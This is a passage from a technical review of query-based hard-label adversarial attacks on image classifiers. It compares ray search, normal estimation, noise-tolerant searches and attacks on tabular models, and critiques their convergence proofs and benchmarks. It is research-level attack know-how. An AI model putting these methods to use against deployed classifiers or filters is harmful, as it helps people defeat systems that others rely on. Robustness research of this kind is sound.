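4. It updates the current direction with the estimated slope, and the accumulated vector with a rescaled version of it.

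The rescaling in the last step corrects for the part of the slope that the turns miss on average. With 200 turns in 150,528 dimensions, the factor is about 1,180, and it also magnifies the noise. The variant ARS-OPT-S searches a smaller space, and with 9,408 dimensions the factor is about 74. PARS-OPT instead adds gradients from surrogate networks. Xu and colleagues also prove faster convergence for an idealised version, under assumptions that real boundaries may not meet.

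The table lists their mean l2 distances on 1,000 ImageNet images against a Swin Transformer, a network that applies attention within small windows of the image. QEBA, CGBA-H and ARS-OPT-S used a reduced search space. The PARS-OPT row shows results with two surrogate models.

| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 45.86 | 10.64 | 50.96 | 12.75 |
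| Tangent Attack | 46.73 | 10.51 | 40.72 | 12.89 |
| Sign-OPT | 53.40 | 9.90 | 44.91 | 19.95 |
| SurFree | 34.28 | 13.06 | 61.31 | 18.73 |
| QEBA | 31.11 | 7.02 | 42.99 | 8.91 |
| CGBA-H | 29.24 | 7.81 | 37.81 | 10.83 |
| ARS-OPT | 41.91 | 7.21 | 38.85 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 23.04 | 3.99 | 34.77 | 3.79 |
| PARS-OPT | 12.73 | 3.23 | 36.53 | 6.90 |

ARS-OPT-S is the fairest comparison with CGBA-H, because both search fewer dimensions and neither uses a surrogate. ARS-OPT-S was ahead throughout, and its final distance was about half of CGBA-H's in untargeted attacks and about a third in targeted ones.

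The results on Inception-v4 were more mixed. In untargeted attacks, CGBA-H was well ahead of ARS-OPT-S after 2,000 queries (15.12 against 25.02) and nearly level with it after 10,000. In targeted attacks, ARS-OPT-S was ahead only at larger query budgets, ending at 7.38 against 11.56. Momentum alone did not always help either. In untargeted attacks on this model, ARS-OPT finished slightly behind Sign-OPT, at 9.30 against 8.79.

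Xu and colleagues did not test CGBA itself. This probably matters little for untargeted attacks, since Reza and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly.

### Comparing directions without measuring them

Ray search can avoid measuring exact distances when the attacker only needs to know which of two directions is better. This has worked best for l∞ distance, where the attacker can consider only directions that move every value up or down by the same amount. Each direction is then a list of plus and minus signs. The 2020 attack RayS starts with all plus signs and flips them in blocks, first large and then smaller. It keeps a flip if the boundary is closer in the new direction, then measures the new distance by binary search.

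*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) replaces that measurement with a comparison. The attacker creates two candidate directions by flipping two neighbouring blocks separately, then queries both at the current perturbation strength. If neither is adversarial, the attacker keeps the old direction. If only one is adversarial, the attacker adopts it. If both are adversarial, the attacker lowers the strength and tries again until the two labels differ or the remaining interval is very short.

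If each candidate is adversarial with probability a at the tested strength, and the two are independent, their labels differ with probability 2a(1 − a). This probability is largest at a = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. The attacker then needs two pairs of queries on average, or four queries, while RayS needed about ten for its binary search.

The best strength to test is therefore the median boundary distance, not the midpoint of the interval. Wang, Zuo and colleagues fitted a curve to measured distances and used it to place the median at about 73% of the current strength. It is that high because most small changes of direction hardly change the distance to the boundary. ADBA-md, a version that uses the median, needed 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison.

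The comparison between RayS and ADBA-md used untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images for each of six networks, with an l∞ limit of 0.05 (about 13 grey levels) and at most 10,000 queries. On ResNet-50, RayS succeeded on 98.8% of images with a mean of 1,244 queries, and ADBA-md succeeded on 99.3% with a mean of 686. Across the six networks, ADBA-md used 35% to 58% fewer queries than RayS. The two attacks flip blocks in almost the same way, so the reduction is good evidence that exact distances are unnecessary for this kind of search.

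The comparison with HopSkipJumpAttack is less reliable. Wang, Zuo and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on only 12.7% of images on ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues had reached a median l∞ distance of 0.057 with it after 1,000 queries, so 10,000 queries should have brought far more than 12.7% of images below 0.05. The ADBA tests did not include CGBA.

The low-cost attack of January 2026 keeps the pairwise comparisons but changes the starting direction and the blocks. To choose the starting direction without using any queries, the attacker measures which frequencies vary most across the source image, draws random noise with the same pattern and keeps only its signs. On ResNet-50, the average strength needed to change the label was 0.078 in this direction, compared with 0.354 in ADBA's starting direction.

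The attacker then flips whole runs of values with the same sign instead of blocks of fixed size. An ImageNet image has about 150,000 separate values but only 6,000 to 20,000 of these runs, depending on the settings. On an adversarially trained network with at most 500 queries, the new start with fixed blocks succeeded on 37.0% of images, compared with 45.0% for ADBA's start. Using runs instead of blocks raised the new start's success rate to 50.5%.

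The main test used 200 ImageNet images with the same l∞ limit of 0.05. On ResNet-50, the low-cost attack succeeded on 55.0% of images within 50 queries, compared with 22.5% for ADBA. The gap narrowed to 97.5% against 93.5% at 1,000 queries, and both attacks had reached 100% by 5,000. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* also reports higher success rates under an l2 limit than SurFree, the Tangent Attack, CGBA and CGBA-H. But these success rates measure how quickly an attack gets below a fixed limit, and the attack stops once it does, so they don't show whether it would come as close to the source as CGBA does with many thousands of queries.

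## What limits how fast and how far the attack converges?

An attack can be fast and still end far from the source. In targeted attacks on Inception-v4, Xu and colleagues compared Prior-OPT, a ray search guided by two surrogate networks, with their own ARS-OPT-S, which uses none. After 2,000 queries, Prior-OPT had the smaller mean distance, 42.6 against 59.2. After 20,000, its distance was 18.0, while that of ARS-OPT-S was 7.4. Speed depends mostly on the number of dimensions and how the attacker uses its queries, while where the attack ends depends more on the shape of the boundary and the starting point.

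### The gain from one random direction

A short calculation shows why these attacks start fast and finish slowly. It assumes that the boundary is flat, the attacker's point lies exactly on it, and pixel limits have no effect. As before, u is the direction from the source to the attacker's point, ψ is the angle between u and the boundary's normal, and w is the part of the normal perpendicular to u, scaled to length 1.

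The attacker picks a random direction v perpendicular to u. If c is the cosine of the angle between v and w, an exact semicircular search ends at distance r/√(1 + c² tan² ψ), the formula derived earlier for an imperfect plane. While c² tan² ψ is small, this cuts the distance by a share of c² tan² ψ / 2. In D dimensions, c² averages about 1/D, so the average cut is

tan² ψ / (2D).

The Boundary Attack has the same limit. If it turns sideways by a small angle θ and then moves inwards by a share α of the distance, the new point is adversarial when

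α ≤ θ c tan ψ − θ²/2.

The right side is largest at θ = c tan ψ, where it again equals c² tan² ψ / 2. Both results are the nearest boundary point in that plane, so no other path in the plane can reach a closer one.

On a flat boundary, cos ψ is the minimum distance divided by the current distance, r. If r is m times the minimum, tan² ψ is m² − 1, so the gain falls sharply as the attack approaches the minimum. The table gives the result for a 224 by 224 colour image when the attack starts in a random direction, along which the boundary is typically about 388 times the minimum distance away.

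| Distance, as a multiple of the minimum | ψ | Average cut from one more direction | Random directions needed to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89.4° | 3% | 14 |
| 10 | 84.3° | 0.03% | 1,500 |
| 2 | 60.0° | 0.001% | 43,000 |
| 1.1 | 24.6° | 0.00007% | 264,000 |

As long as r is several times the minimum, the squared distance is inversely proportional to the number of directions tried. The later part of one untargeted run that Brendel and colleagues show fits this well. As queries increased from 42,213 to 200,667, a factor of 4.8, the mean squared change fell by a factor of 5.1. The early part was much faster than this proportionality would give. As queries increased from 1,053 to 8,272, a factor of 7.9, the mean squared change fell by a factor of about 180. The boundary is probably far from flat over such large distances, and the attack may find nearer parts of it along the way.

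### The gain per query

The average cut assumes that the attacker finds the best point in every plane, which takes several queries. The Boundary Attack instead has to choose its step sizes before it knows c. With the best possible fixed choice, it gains about a sixth of the average cut per proposal. A proposal at those settings takes about 1.3 queries, so the gain per query is about an eighth. (This slightly understates the walk, because a successful step usually ends a little inside the adversarial region, which makes the next step easier.)

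SurFree abandons about half of its directions but loses little, because the half with the largest c² contains 93% of the total gain. If it uses six queries on an average direction, each query yields about 15% of the average cut, hardly more than in an ideally tuned random walk. SurFree's practical advantage is that it finds a suitable angle in each plane, whereas the walk's step sizes have to be tuned from noisy success rates.

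### The accuracy of an estimated normal

To estimate the normal, an attacker sends N probes around the boundary point, reverses the ones that are not adversarial, and adds all N together. Suppose the boundary is flat over the length of the probes, each probe has length 1, and all directions are equally likely.

Each signed probe has a positive component along the normal, which averages √(2/(πD)). These components add up to N·√(2/(πD)). The rest of each probe has a length close to 1 and points in a random direction along the boundary. N such vectors mostly cancel and add up to a length of about √N. The cosine between the sum and the true normal is therefore about

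N·√(2/(πD)) / √N = √(2N/(πD)),

as long as N is far below D. For 100 probes in 150,528 dimensions this is 0.021, or an angle of 88.8 degrees, which agrees with the 0.02 that Li and colleagues calculated for QEBA.

Xu and colleagues prove a closely related result for probes that are perpendicular to one another. The expected squared cosine of their estimate is

(1/D) · (1 + 2(N − 1)/π).

For one probe this is 1/D, the same as for a random direction, and for many probes it approaches the formula above. Reaching a cosine of only 0.5 would take about 59,000 perpendicular probes on a 224 by 224 image.

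Such poor estimates are useful because random directions are so much worse. While ψ is large, an estimate from N probes makes c² about 2N/π times as large as a random direction does. One semicircular search in the estimated plane therefore gains as much as 0.64·N exact searches in random planes. If the search itself takes S queries, the gain per query is

0.64 · N / (N + S)

times the average cut from one random direction. With CGBA's S of about 18, this is 0.23 for 10 probes, 0.40 for 30, 0.54 for 100 and 0.60 for 300. The estimate spreads the cost of a search over many probes, each of which takes only one query. A random plane needs a search of its own, which is why SurFree stays near 0.15.

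The advantage shrinks near the end of an attack, when the angle ψ between u and the normal is small. Most of the estimate then repeats what the attacker already knows, and its useful part is multiplied by sin² ψ. At ψ = 45°, where the distance is 41% above the minimum, half of the advantage remains.

The formula also helps with the dispute over whether estimating is worthwhile. As long as N is well above S, the gain per query barely depends on N. This agrees with Maho and colleagues' observation that the number of probes hardly affected HopSkipJumpAttack's speed. But the gain per query falls once N is no longer large compared with S, so the observation does not extend to zero probes.

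Estimating the normal improves the rate by only a constant factor. With or without it, four times as many queries should halve the distance while the attack is still far from the minimum. The median distances Reza and colleagues report for ResNet-50 fell a little faster between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, by a factor of 2.1 for HopSkipJumpAttack, 2.4 for CGBA and 2.7 for SurFree.

### Smaller search spaces

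Both kinds of gain are proportional to 1/D, so searching fewer dimensions can increase them. Searching a subspace with n dimensions replaces D with n, but the subspace contains only a fraction ρ of the normal's length, so the smallest adversarial change inside it is 1/ρ times the true minimum. With few queries, the distance is proportional to √n/ρ.

QEBA's subspaces have a sixteenth of the full space's dimensions, and Li and colleagues reported a ρ of about 0.5. On a flat boundary, searching such a subspace instead of the full space should halve the distance early on (√(1/16)/0.5 = 0.5) but double the final distance. At a typical gain of 0.55 per query, searching the full space would give a smaller distance only after roughly 80,000 queries, far beyond the budgets in most tests.

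Measured results only partly follow this pattern. Maho and colleagues ran SurFree with directions from several frequency bands, and the table gives the mean distances on ImageNet.

| Directions drawn from | Share of dimensions | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 27.23 | 17.20 |
| Frequencies of the whole image | 50% | 26.50 | 15.35 |
| | 25% | 32.08 | 21.23 |
| Frequencies of 8 by 8 blocks | 50% | 19.49 | 10.69 |
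| | 25% | 18.26 | 9.93 |
| The same blocks, shaped after the source | 50% | 17.38 | 10.22 |
| | 25% | 18.20 | 10.61 |

With frequencies of the whole image, halving the space helped, but halving it again hurt. Maho and colleagues explain that a restricted attack converges faster but to a larger distance. That is very unlikely to be the reason here, because a distance of 21 after 1,000 queries is still far above the smallest change available. Rahmati and colleagues report that restricting GeoDA to low frequencies of the whole image, which kept fewer than 4% of the dimensions, cut its distances by about 27%. The way SurFree draws its directions may be responsible.

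The choice of frequencies mattered more than their number. Using blocks instead of the whole image cut the distance at 1,000 queries by 30% with half the dimensions and by 53% with a quarter. Plain blocks with a quarter of the dimensions gave the best result at 1,000 queries, slightly better than the version Maho and colleagues adopted, which did better at 100 queries.

CGBA's results show the expected trade-off more clearly. In untargeted attacks, Reza and colleagues measured nearly equal medians for reduction factors of 12 and 4 (2.39 and 2.42) after 2,500 queries, but after 10,000 the smaller space, from factor 12, did much worse. By then the attacker had sent almost ten queries for each of that space's 1,045 dimensions, so the space itself was probably limiting the attack.

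In targeted attacks, the size of the space hardly affected the early results. CGBA-H's median after 1,000 queries stayed between 55.3 and 57.9 for all five factors, whereas CGBA's untargeted median more than halved between the largest space and the best one. An accurate normal is perhaps less useful while the target region is still narrow and strongly curved. After 10,000 queries, the smallest space was clearly the worst for targeted attacks too, with a median of 15.9 compared with 9.6 for a factor of 4.

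### How many probes in each round

HopSkipJumpAttack and CGBA increase the number of probes in proportion to √t, so that the random error of the estimate falls as the attack proceeds. GeoDA increases the number geometrically.

Rahmati and colleagues derive GeoDA's rule from a bound on the final error. An error in an early round matters less, because each later round shrinks it by a factor λ. The best division of a fixed number of queries minimises

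Σ λ^(−i) rᵢ / √Nᵢ,

where rᵢ is the distance and Nᵢ the number of probes in round i. Setting the derivatives equal gives an Nᵢ proportional to (λ^(−i) rᵢ)^(2/3). If the distance stays about the same from round to round, each round should use λ^(−2/3) times as many probes as the one before.

They chose λ = 0.6 after trying different values on ten images, and gave the first round 70 probes. The number of probes grows by a factor of 1.41 per round. Fourteen rounds use about 20,000 queries, including about 5,900 in the last round. In their test, this schedule did better than equal batches and much better than a single large batch.

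However, the distance shrinks from round to round. GeoDA's median in the full space fell from 11.76 after six rounds to 1.06 after fourteen, or about 26% per round. With this decline included, the same formula gives a best growth factor of about 1.15 instead of 1.41. The published schedule may therefore save too many queries for the last rounds, although the estimate of λ is rough.

While the attacker is probing, its best distance does not change. In a 20,000-query run, GeoDA's best point stays the same from about query 14,250 until the last estimate is complete, so an attacker who stops at query 19,000 gains nothing from the last 4,750 queries. Late in a run, HopSkipJumpAttack goes much shorter stretches without improvement, at about 650 queries in round 42.

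Maho and colleagues note that earlier papers hid these plateaus by plotting the distance against the number of rounds. Averaging over images doesn't remove them, because the schedule puts the estimates at the same query counts for every image. So a comparison at a single query budget can measure one attack just before it improves and another just after.

### What HopSkipJumpAttack's theorem covers

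The rates above are for a flat boundary, which has only one closest point. On a curved boundary, even convergence is not obvious, and several papers prove results about it.

Chen and colleagues analyse a version of HopSkipJumpAttack that knows the exact gradient of S. They consider two classes and assume that the gradient changes at a limited rate and never gets close to zero on the boundary. In round t, the attacker steps a distance r·t^(−q) along the normal and returns to the boundary by a radial search. Theorem 1 states that for any q strictly between 1/2 and 1,

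0 ≤ 1 − cos ψ ≤ C·t^(q−1),

where C is a constant. The angle ψ therefore goes to zero, and the attack converges to a stationary point, where sliding along the boundary gains nothing to first order. Such a point may be the nearest one, a local minimum or even the far pole of a round region.

The algorithm uses q = 1/2, which the theorem excludes. The proof sums the errors from curvature, which are proportional to the squares of the relative steps, t^(−2q), and this sum is finite only if q is greater than 1/2. The mismatch matters little in practice, because q = 0.51 would satisfy the condition and shorten the step in round 42 by only 4%.

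The published proof has a weakness in its last step, which relies on the claim that the terms shrink faster than 1/t because their sum is finite. This is true if the terms decrease steadily, but a finite sum can also contain rare, larger terms. Without that claim, the proof shows only that the stated rate holds in infinitely many rounds, not in every round. Convergence itself can probably still be proved, because late steps are short and the angle cannot change much in any one of them.

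The assumption of exact gradients matters most in practice. A real attacker works with estimates whose cosine with the normal is a few hundredths, and Theorem 1 does not cover this case.

### SurFree's argument and GeoDA's theorems

SurFree's guarantee for a flat boundary requires exact searches in D − 1 mutually perpendicular directions. In practice, the attack makes each new direction perpendicular only to the last 100, gives up on directions with a small gain, and on ImageNet draws its directions from half of the frequencies. It can still converge to the closest boundary point in that half. With independent random directions, however, D exact searches leave on average 37% of the initial sin² ψ, whereas perpendicular directions would leave none.

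For curved boundaries, Maho and colleagues assume a smooth, convex surface and rely on known results for coordinate descent, but convergence depends on which side is convex. If the adversarial region is convex, it has only one point where ψ is zero, and that point is the nearest. At any other point, some plane has a nonzero ψ, and a semicircle in that plane enters the adversarial region and leads to a closer point. If the source's region is convex, there may be many local minima, and the semicircular search can stall at the far pole, which is a maximum of the distance. Coordinate descent would not stop there because it finds the best point along each direction, while the semicircular search only finds a crossing.

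Rahmati and colleagues prove that, with unlimited queries, GeoDA's normal-ray search converges linearly to the minimum distance r if κr is below 1, where κ bounds the boundary's absolute curvature. Linear convergence means that each round eventually multiplies the excess over r by a fixed factor λ below 1.

This condition does not guarantee convergence from every starting point, as the parabola from the section on curvature shows. With p = 0.6h, the nearest point is the tip at distance h, and κr is 0.83. An attacker who knows the exact normals converges to the tip from any starting point closer than 1.39h. From farther away, each round moves the point outwards until the ray misses the adversarial region, even though boundary points up to 2.53h away are visible from the source. In this example, the attack does converge if κ times the starting distance is below 1, which is a much stricter condition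 at the beginning of an attack.

For a limited number of queries, a second theorem's bound includes an error term for each round, proportional to rᵢ/√Nᵢ, with a constant that grows as the square root of the number of dimensions. GeoDA searches about 5,600 dimensions and uses about 5,900 probes in its last round, so the bound allows an error about as large as the distance rᵢ itself. The bound is useful for dividing the queries among rounds but gives little information about how close the attack comes.

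The two theorems also show why a single very accurate estimate is not enough: more probes reduce only the random error, and reducing the error from curvature requires more rounds.

### The rates proved for ray search

In December 2025, Xu and colleagues proved that after T rounds, an idealised version of their momentum method gets within a constant times 1/T² of the best distance. For Sign-OPT, they proved a rate of (ln T)/T. Both results assume that the distance to the boundary, as a function of the direction vector, is smooth and convex.

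Assuming convexity forces the distance to be the same in every direction. Lengthening a direction vector changes neither the ray nor the distance along it. Convexity requires the distance at any point between two vectors to be at most a weighted average of their distances. Since either vector can be lengthened freely, the same ray between them can be written with any weights, so its distance is at most the smaller of the two. Any direction can be placed between any other direction and a suitable third one, so no direction can have a larger distance than another. The boundary must then be a sphere around the source, which leaves nothing to optimise.

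The theorem may still describe what happens near a good solution. For a flat boundary at distance d, the direction can be written as n + z, where n is the unit normal and z is perpendicular to it. The distance to the boundary along that direction is then d·√(1 + ‖z‖²), which is convex in z. But this covers only one slice of the space and does not rule out minima elsewhere.

The bound also depends on dimension. Each round contributes in proportion to the expected squared cosine of the estimate, which is about 1/1,180 for 200 probes in 150,528 dimensions. Unless the constants are unusually favourable, the 1/T² decline starts only after a thousand rounds or more, which takes at least 200,000 queries. In a 9,408-dimensional subspace the squared cosine is about 1/74, so the decline can begin within the query budgets that Xu and colleagues tested. This may partly explain why ARS-OPT-S did so much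 better than ARS-OPT in most of their tests.

### Evidence of local minima

None of these results rules out an attack settling at the wrong point. The clearest evidence that this happens comes from Brendel and colleagues, who attacked one image ten times. Five runs ended with a mean squared change between 4.4 and 4.8 × 10⁻⁸, and the other five between 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. The two groups differ by a factor of about 1.5 in distance (2.2 in squared distance), while runs within a group differ by less than 5% in distance.

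Brendel and colleagues call the attack very stable with respect to the starting point. That is fair in that the change to the image is invisible at either minimum, but a 50% error is more serious for someone measuring a network's robustness. If a run is equally likely to end at either minimum, the better of two runs reaches the lower one three times out of four, though each full run takes about 1.2 million queries. The experiment covers only one image, so it doesn't show how common such pairs of minima are.

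An untargeted attack can also get stuck on the boundary of one wrong class. Each wrong class has its own piece of the boundary, with its own point closest to the original image. An attack that starts in the "stingray" region probes only that region's boundary until one of the points it tests happens to land in another class. This probably explains why, in tests by Maho and colleagues, QEBA often kept the label of its random starting image and sometimes ended far from the best solution.

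A flat curve does not prove that an attack has reached a local minimum. In targeted attacks on a PreActResNet-18, Reza and colleagues measured a median of 1.053 for AHA at 7,500 queries and at every later budget up to 20,000. CGBA had reached 0.247 by 20,000 queries. A median unchanged to three decimals suggests that AHA had stopped moving on most images, but its step sizes could have caused this as easily as a local minimum on the boundary.

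*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* describes TtBA, another attack based on normals, as using curvature to recognise and escape local optima. Xu and colleagues attribute part of ARS-OPT-S's success in targeted attacks to a lower risk of local minima, but their comparison of distances cannot show whether the gain comes from avoiding local minima or from faster progress.

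### Choosing where to start

Targeted attacks usually start from one arbitrary image of the target class, and Chen and colleagues suggested looking for better starting points. Reza and colleagues pick the best of 50 images from that class, which takes only about 110 extra queries.

Checking more images takes few queries because each one needs only a single query to compare it with the best distance so far, and only an improvement requires a binary search. If the images come in random order, the k-th is the best so far with probability 1/k, so images 2 to 50 produce 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50 ≈ 3.5 improvements on average. With 49 comparisons and about 18 queries per search, the total is about 112 queries. Going from 50 images to 100 would take only about 60 more.

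Reza and colleagues found that the better start helped against all four of their ImageNet networks, and that both CGBA and CGBA-H converged faster from it. It is less clear whether it also leads to a better end point. The method chooses the image whose boundary is closest along a straight line, but that image may still lie in a part of the target region whose nearest point is a poor one. TEA's edge-based start gives some reason for doubt, since its large lead at 1,000 queries had almost disappeared by 20,000. An attacker might avoid a bad local minimum by continuing from several of the 50 images for a while before choosing one, but this would divide the queries among them.

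## What do noisy, rounded or defended classifiers do to the search?

The searches described so far assume that the classifier always gives the same input the same label and accepts inputs of any precision. A deployed classifier may do neither. Its labels can vary if several versions of a model share the traffic, or if the owner adds randomness as a defence. Inputs sent as ordinary image files are rounded to 256 levels for each value.

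### One wrong label

A wrong answer makes a binary search discard the half that contains the boundary, and the search never goes back to it. Suppose positions run from 0 at the source to 1 at the adversarial end, and the label changes at 0.3. The first query, at 0.5, should return an adversarial label. If it returns the source's label by mistake, the search continues between 0.5 and 1, where every point is adversarial, and closes in on 0.5, which is 67% farther from the source than the boundary is. If the label changes at 0.6 instead, a wrong first answer also leads the search to 0.5, but the point it returns is not adversarial.

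If one label in 20 is wrong, HopSkipJumpAttack's 26-query search on a 224 by 224 image finishes without an error only 26% of the time (0.95²⁶). Only errors in the last few queries are harmless. An earlier error usually leaves the point too far from the boundary for the probes to reach it, so the estimate of the normal fails too.

In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) measured the damage on 500 MNIST images by replacing a share of the labels with other labels chosen at random. An attack on a noisy classifier may finish on the wrong side of the boundary, so they measured the distance to the true boundary in the direction the attack had found. The paper reports the results on two different scales, so only the ratios between the median distances below are meaningful.

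| Attack | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | Queries at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.61 | 2.16 | 3.67 | 13,333 |
| The same, best of three votes | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.32 | 42,009 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.46 | 15.58 | 15.84 | 27,561 |
| The same, best of three votes | 0.49 | 15.60 | 15.90 | 82,716 |
| PopSkipJump | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 17,856 |

With 5% wrong labels, HopSkipJumpAttack's distance more than tripled and the Boundary Attack's grew 34-fold. The Boundary Attack's random walk is probably affected more because a single false "adversarial" label can move it across the boundary, leaving it no adversarial point to return to. Querying three times and taking the majority label reduces the error rate from 5% to about 0.7%. This corrects most of HopSkipJumpAttack's short searches, but 27,500 votes would still include up to 200 wrong answers, and voting did not improve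 the Boundary Attack's results.

### A search that allows for errors

PopSkipJump follows the same rounds as HopSkipJumpAttack but replaces the binary search. Let x be the position on the line, from 0 at the adversarial end to 1 at the source. The attacker assumes that the probability of getting the source's own label follows an S-shaped curve,

p(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + e^(−4s(x − z))),

where z is the position of the boundary, s describes how sharply the answers change there, and ε is the share of wrong answers far from it.

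At first, the attacker treats all values of z, s and ε on a grid as equally likely. It queries the point whose answer should reveal the most about the three numbers, updates their probabilities by Bayes's rule, and repeats. A wrong answer makes the true position look less likely but does not rule it out, so later answers can correct the mistake. If the classifier is noiseless, the procedure becomes an ordinary binary search.

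About every ten queries, the attacker recalculates how many probes the next estimate of the normal will need. It stops the search when the last ten search queries have changed that number by ten or less, because more precision is then no longer worth the extra queries.

To set the number of probes, the attacker works out how accurate HopSkipJumpAttack's estimate would be without noise and sends enough probes to match it. For a sharp boundary with a share ε of flipped labels, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive an expected cosine with the true normal of about

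1 / √(1 + π(D − 1) / (2N(1 − 2ε)²))

for N probes. Noise therefore multiplies the required number of probes by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.23 at 5% and 1.56 at 10%. In the MNIST test, the total number of queries rose by about 25% at both noise levels. The increase at 10% was probably smaller than the formula suggests because a random wrong label on an adversarial image is usually still an adversarial label.

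Other kinds of noise require many more queries. If the classifier picks its label at random according to its scores, its answers near the boundary are almost random, and very short probes give hardly any information. PopSkipJump therefore uses far longer probes than HopSkipJumpAttack. In noiseless tests, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that lengthening the probes this much hardly affected HopSkipJumpAttack's results. Even with longer probes, an attack under heavy noise could take a million queries, compared with about 14,000 without noise.

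They also tested three randomised defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10: switching off random units in the network, adding noise to the input, and cropping and resizing the image at random. Against these defences, PopSkipJump reached about the same distance as HopSkipJumpAttack did on the undefended networks. Randomness therefore increased the number of queries the attack needed but didn't move the boundary. Brendel and colleagues had expected label-only attacks to cope well with randomness. Their own attack didn't, but a search designed for noise can if the attacker is able to make enough queries.

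### Probes smaller than one grey level

The methods that estimate a normal use probes far smaller than the smallest change an image file can store. CGBA's probes have a standard deviation of 0.0002 per value, about 0.05 of a grey level (1/255, or 0.0039).

Suppose the attacker has saved its boundary point as an 8-bit image and the service rounds every query to 8 bits. A value then changes only if the probe moves it by at least half a level, which is almost ten standard deviations. In practice, every probe in the batch rounds back to the saved image, so all the queries test the same point.

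If the attacker keeps the boundary point in floating-point numbers and only the service rounds the values, the probes have some effect, but rounding distorts them. In the full image space, about 4% of the values lie close enough to a rounding threshold for a CGBA probe to push them across, and each of these jumps by a whole level. The change the classifier receives is about four times longer than the one the attacker sent, and the cosine between the two is only about 0.25. HopSkipJumpAttack's probes, of length R/D, are even smaller. At a distance of 10, each probe changes every value by 0.00004 of a level before rounding and pushes only about five of the 150,528 values across a threshold.

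Rounding also moves the boundary point. The rounding errors add up to a typical shift of 0.001 along the normal, ten times CGBA's search tolerance of 0.0001, so a point just inside the adversarial region ends up outside it about half the time.

The smallest distances in the literature are unlikely to hold once the images are saved as 8-bit files. At the Boundary Attack's median distance of 0.12 on ResNet-50, an evenly spread change is far below half a grey level per value, so rounding restores the source. An 8-bit image at that distance can differ from its source in fewer than 1,000 values, even if each changes by only one level. Rounding affects larger changes much less, typically increasing a distance of 2.5 to about 2.54, although the image may need to move slightly further past the decision boundary to stay adversarial. Floating-point distances of several grey levels are therefore still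 plausible for 8-bit images, but reaching them may take a different number of queries on a service that rounds.

Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) argue in *RoBIC*, a robustness benchmark, that ignoring rounding is a mistake, because a real attacker submits an image and cannot access the numbers inside the model. They found that black-box attacks did better with rounding at every step than with rounding only at the end. With rounded images and an EfficientNet, SurFree was well ahead of QEBA and GeoDA and levelled off within 3,000 queries, while the other two were still improving after 5,000. In the earlier floating-point test on a ResNet-18, QEBA had overtaken SurFree by about 3,750 queries. Rounding should harm SurFree less because it sends no tiny probes, but the two tests also differ in network and measure. SurFree's inventors ran both tests.

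### Filters and resizing

Most services also crop, resize or compress an image before classifying it. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, placed such steps in front of a ResNet-18 and ran standard attacks that did not account for them. They tuned each attack's settings for each case. The table gives the mean l2 distances, measured on the images the attacker sends.

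| Step before the classifier | HopSkipJumpAttack, untargeted | HopSkipJumpAttack, targeted | QEBA, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 32.2 | 19.1 |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 38.2 | 22.2 |
| Round to 4 bits (16 levels) | 9.7 | 63.7 | 56.4 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 63.2 | 52.7 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224 pixels, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 153.4 | 90.5 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224 pixels, bilinear | 25.5 | 188.4 | 90.3 |

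The classifier gives the same label to all images that look alike after preprocessing, so many queries provide no new information. QEBA's distance levelled off after about 10,000 queries, so adding more did not solve the problem.

The distances with and without resizing aren't directly comparable because the images have different sizes. An image 1,024 pixels wide has about 21 times as many values as one 224 pixels wide, so the same change per value gives a distance 4.57 times as large. Multiplying the distance without resizing, 3.6, by 4.57 gives 16.5, which matches the measured distance for nearest-pixel shrinking. The change per value is therefore the same in both cases, about 2.4 grey levels, but with resizing the attacker also changes the 95% of pixels that the service discards. Bilinear shrinking, which blends neighbouring pixels, increases the distance by another 55%.

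Preprocessing is still not a dependable defence. Sitawarin and colleagues show that an attacker who knows the preprocessing can restore much of the attack's lost effectiveness.

A filter applied only after the search can undo the attack. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) applied coarser rounding, median smoothing and JPEG compression to finished adversarial images, and most of them returned to their correct class. The attacks had stopped just past the boundary, so a small change was enough to move the images back across it. If the same filter had been in place from the start, the attack would have searched for the filtered classifier's boundary instead.

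### Tables with categories

Rounding is a mild problem compared with data that have no intermediate values. A credit application may list an income, which can vary almost continuously, and a type of employment, which cannot. A straight line between two applications then passes through points that are not valid applications.

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the binary search to such data. The attack orders and weights the features by SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's prediction. It makes increasingly large valid changes to a row of the table until the label changes. It then runs a binary search between the last row with the original label and the first with a different one, and moves categories to the nearest valid value. Finally, it moves one feature at a time back towards its original value and keeps each change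 that leaves the row adversarial.

They tested eight models on five public datasets, including credit approvals, Titanic passengers and tic-tac-toe positions. Targeted attacks succeeded on 95% to 100% of rows, with at most 10 iterations per row. These rates are hard to compare with the image results because the paper reports neither distances nor query counts. One iteration can take several queries, and calculating SHAP values normally also requires many runs of the model. Some of the models were also weak. RoBERTa, a language model, classified only 22% of the tic-tac-toe positions correctly before fine-tuning, so changing its answer proves little.

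The binary search also works on tabular data because it needs only two endpoints with different labels. The semicircular search is harder to transfer. If all the features are categorical, as in tic-tac-toe, the boundary is a gap between neighbouring valid rows and has no normal. Decision trees cause a similar problem even with continuous features, because their boundaries consist of flat pieces that meet at right angles.

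### Hidden gradients and adversarial training

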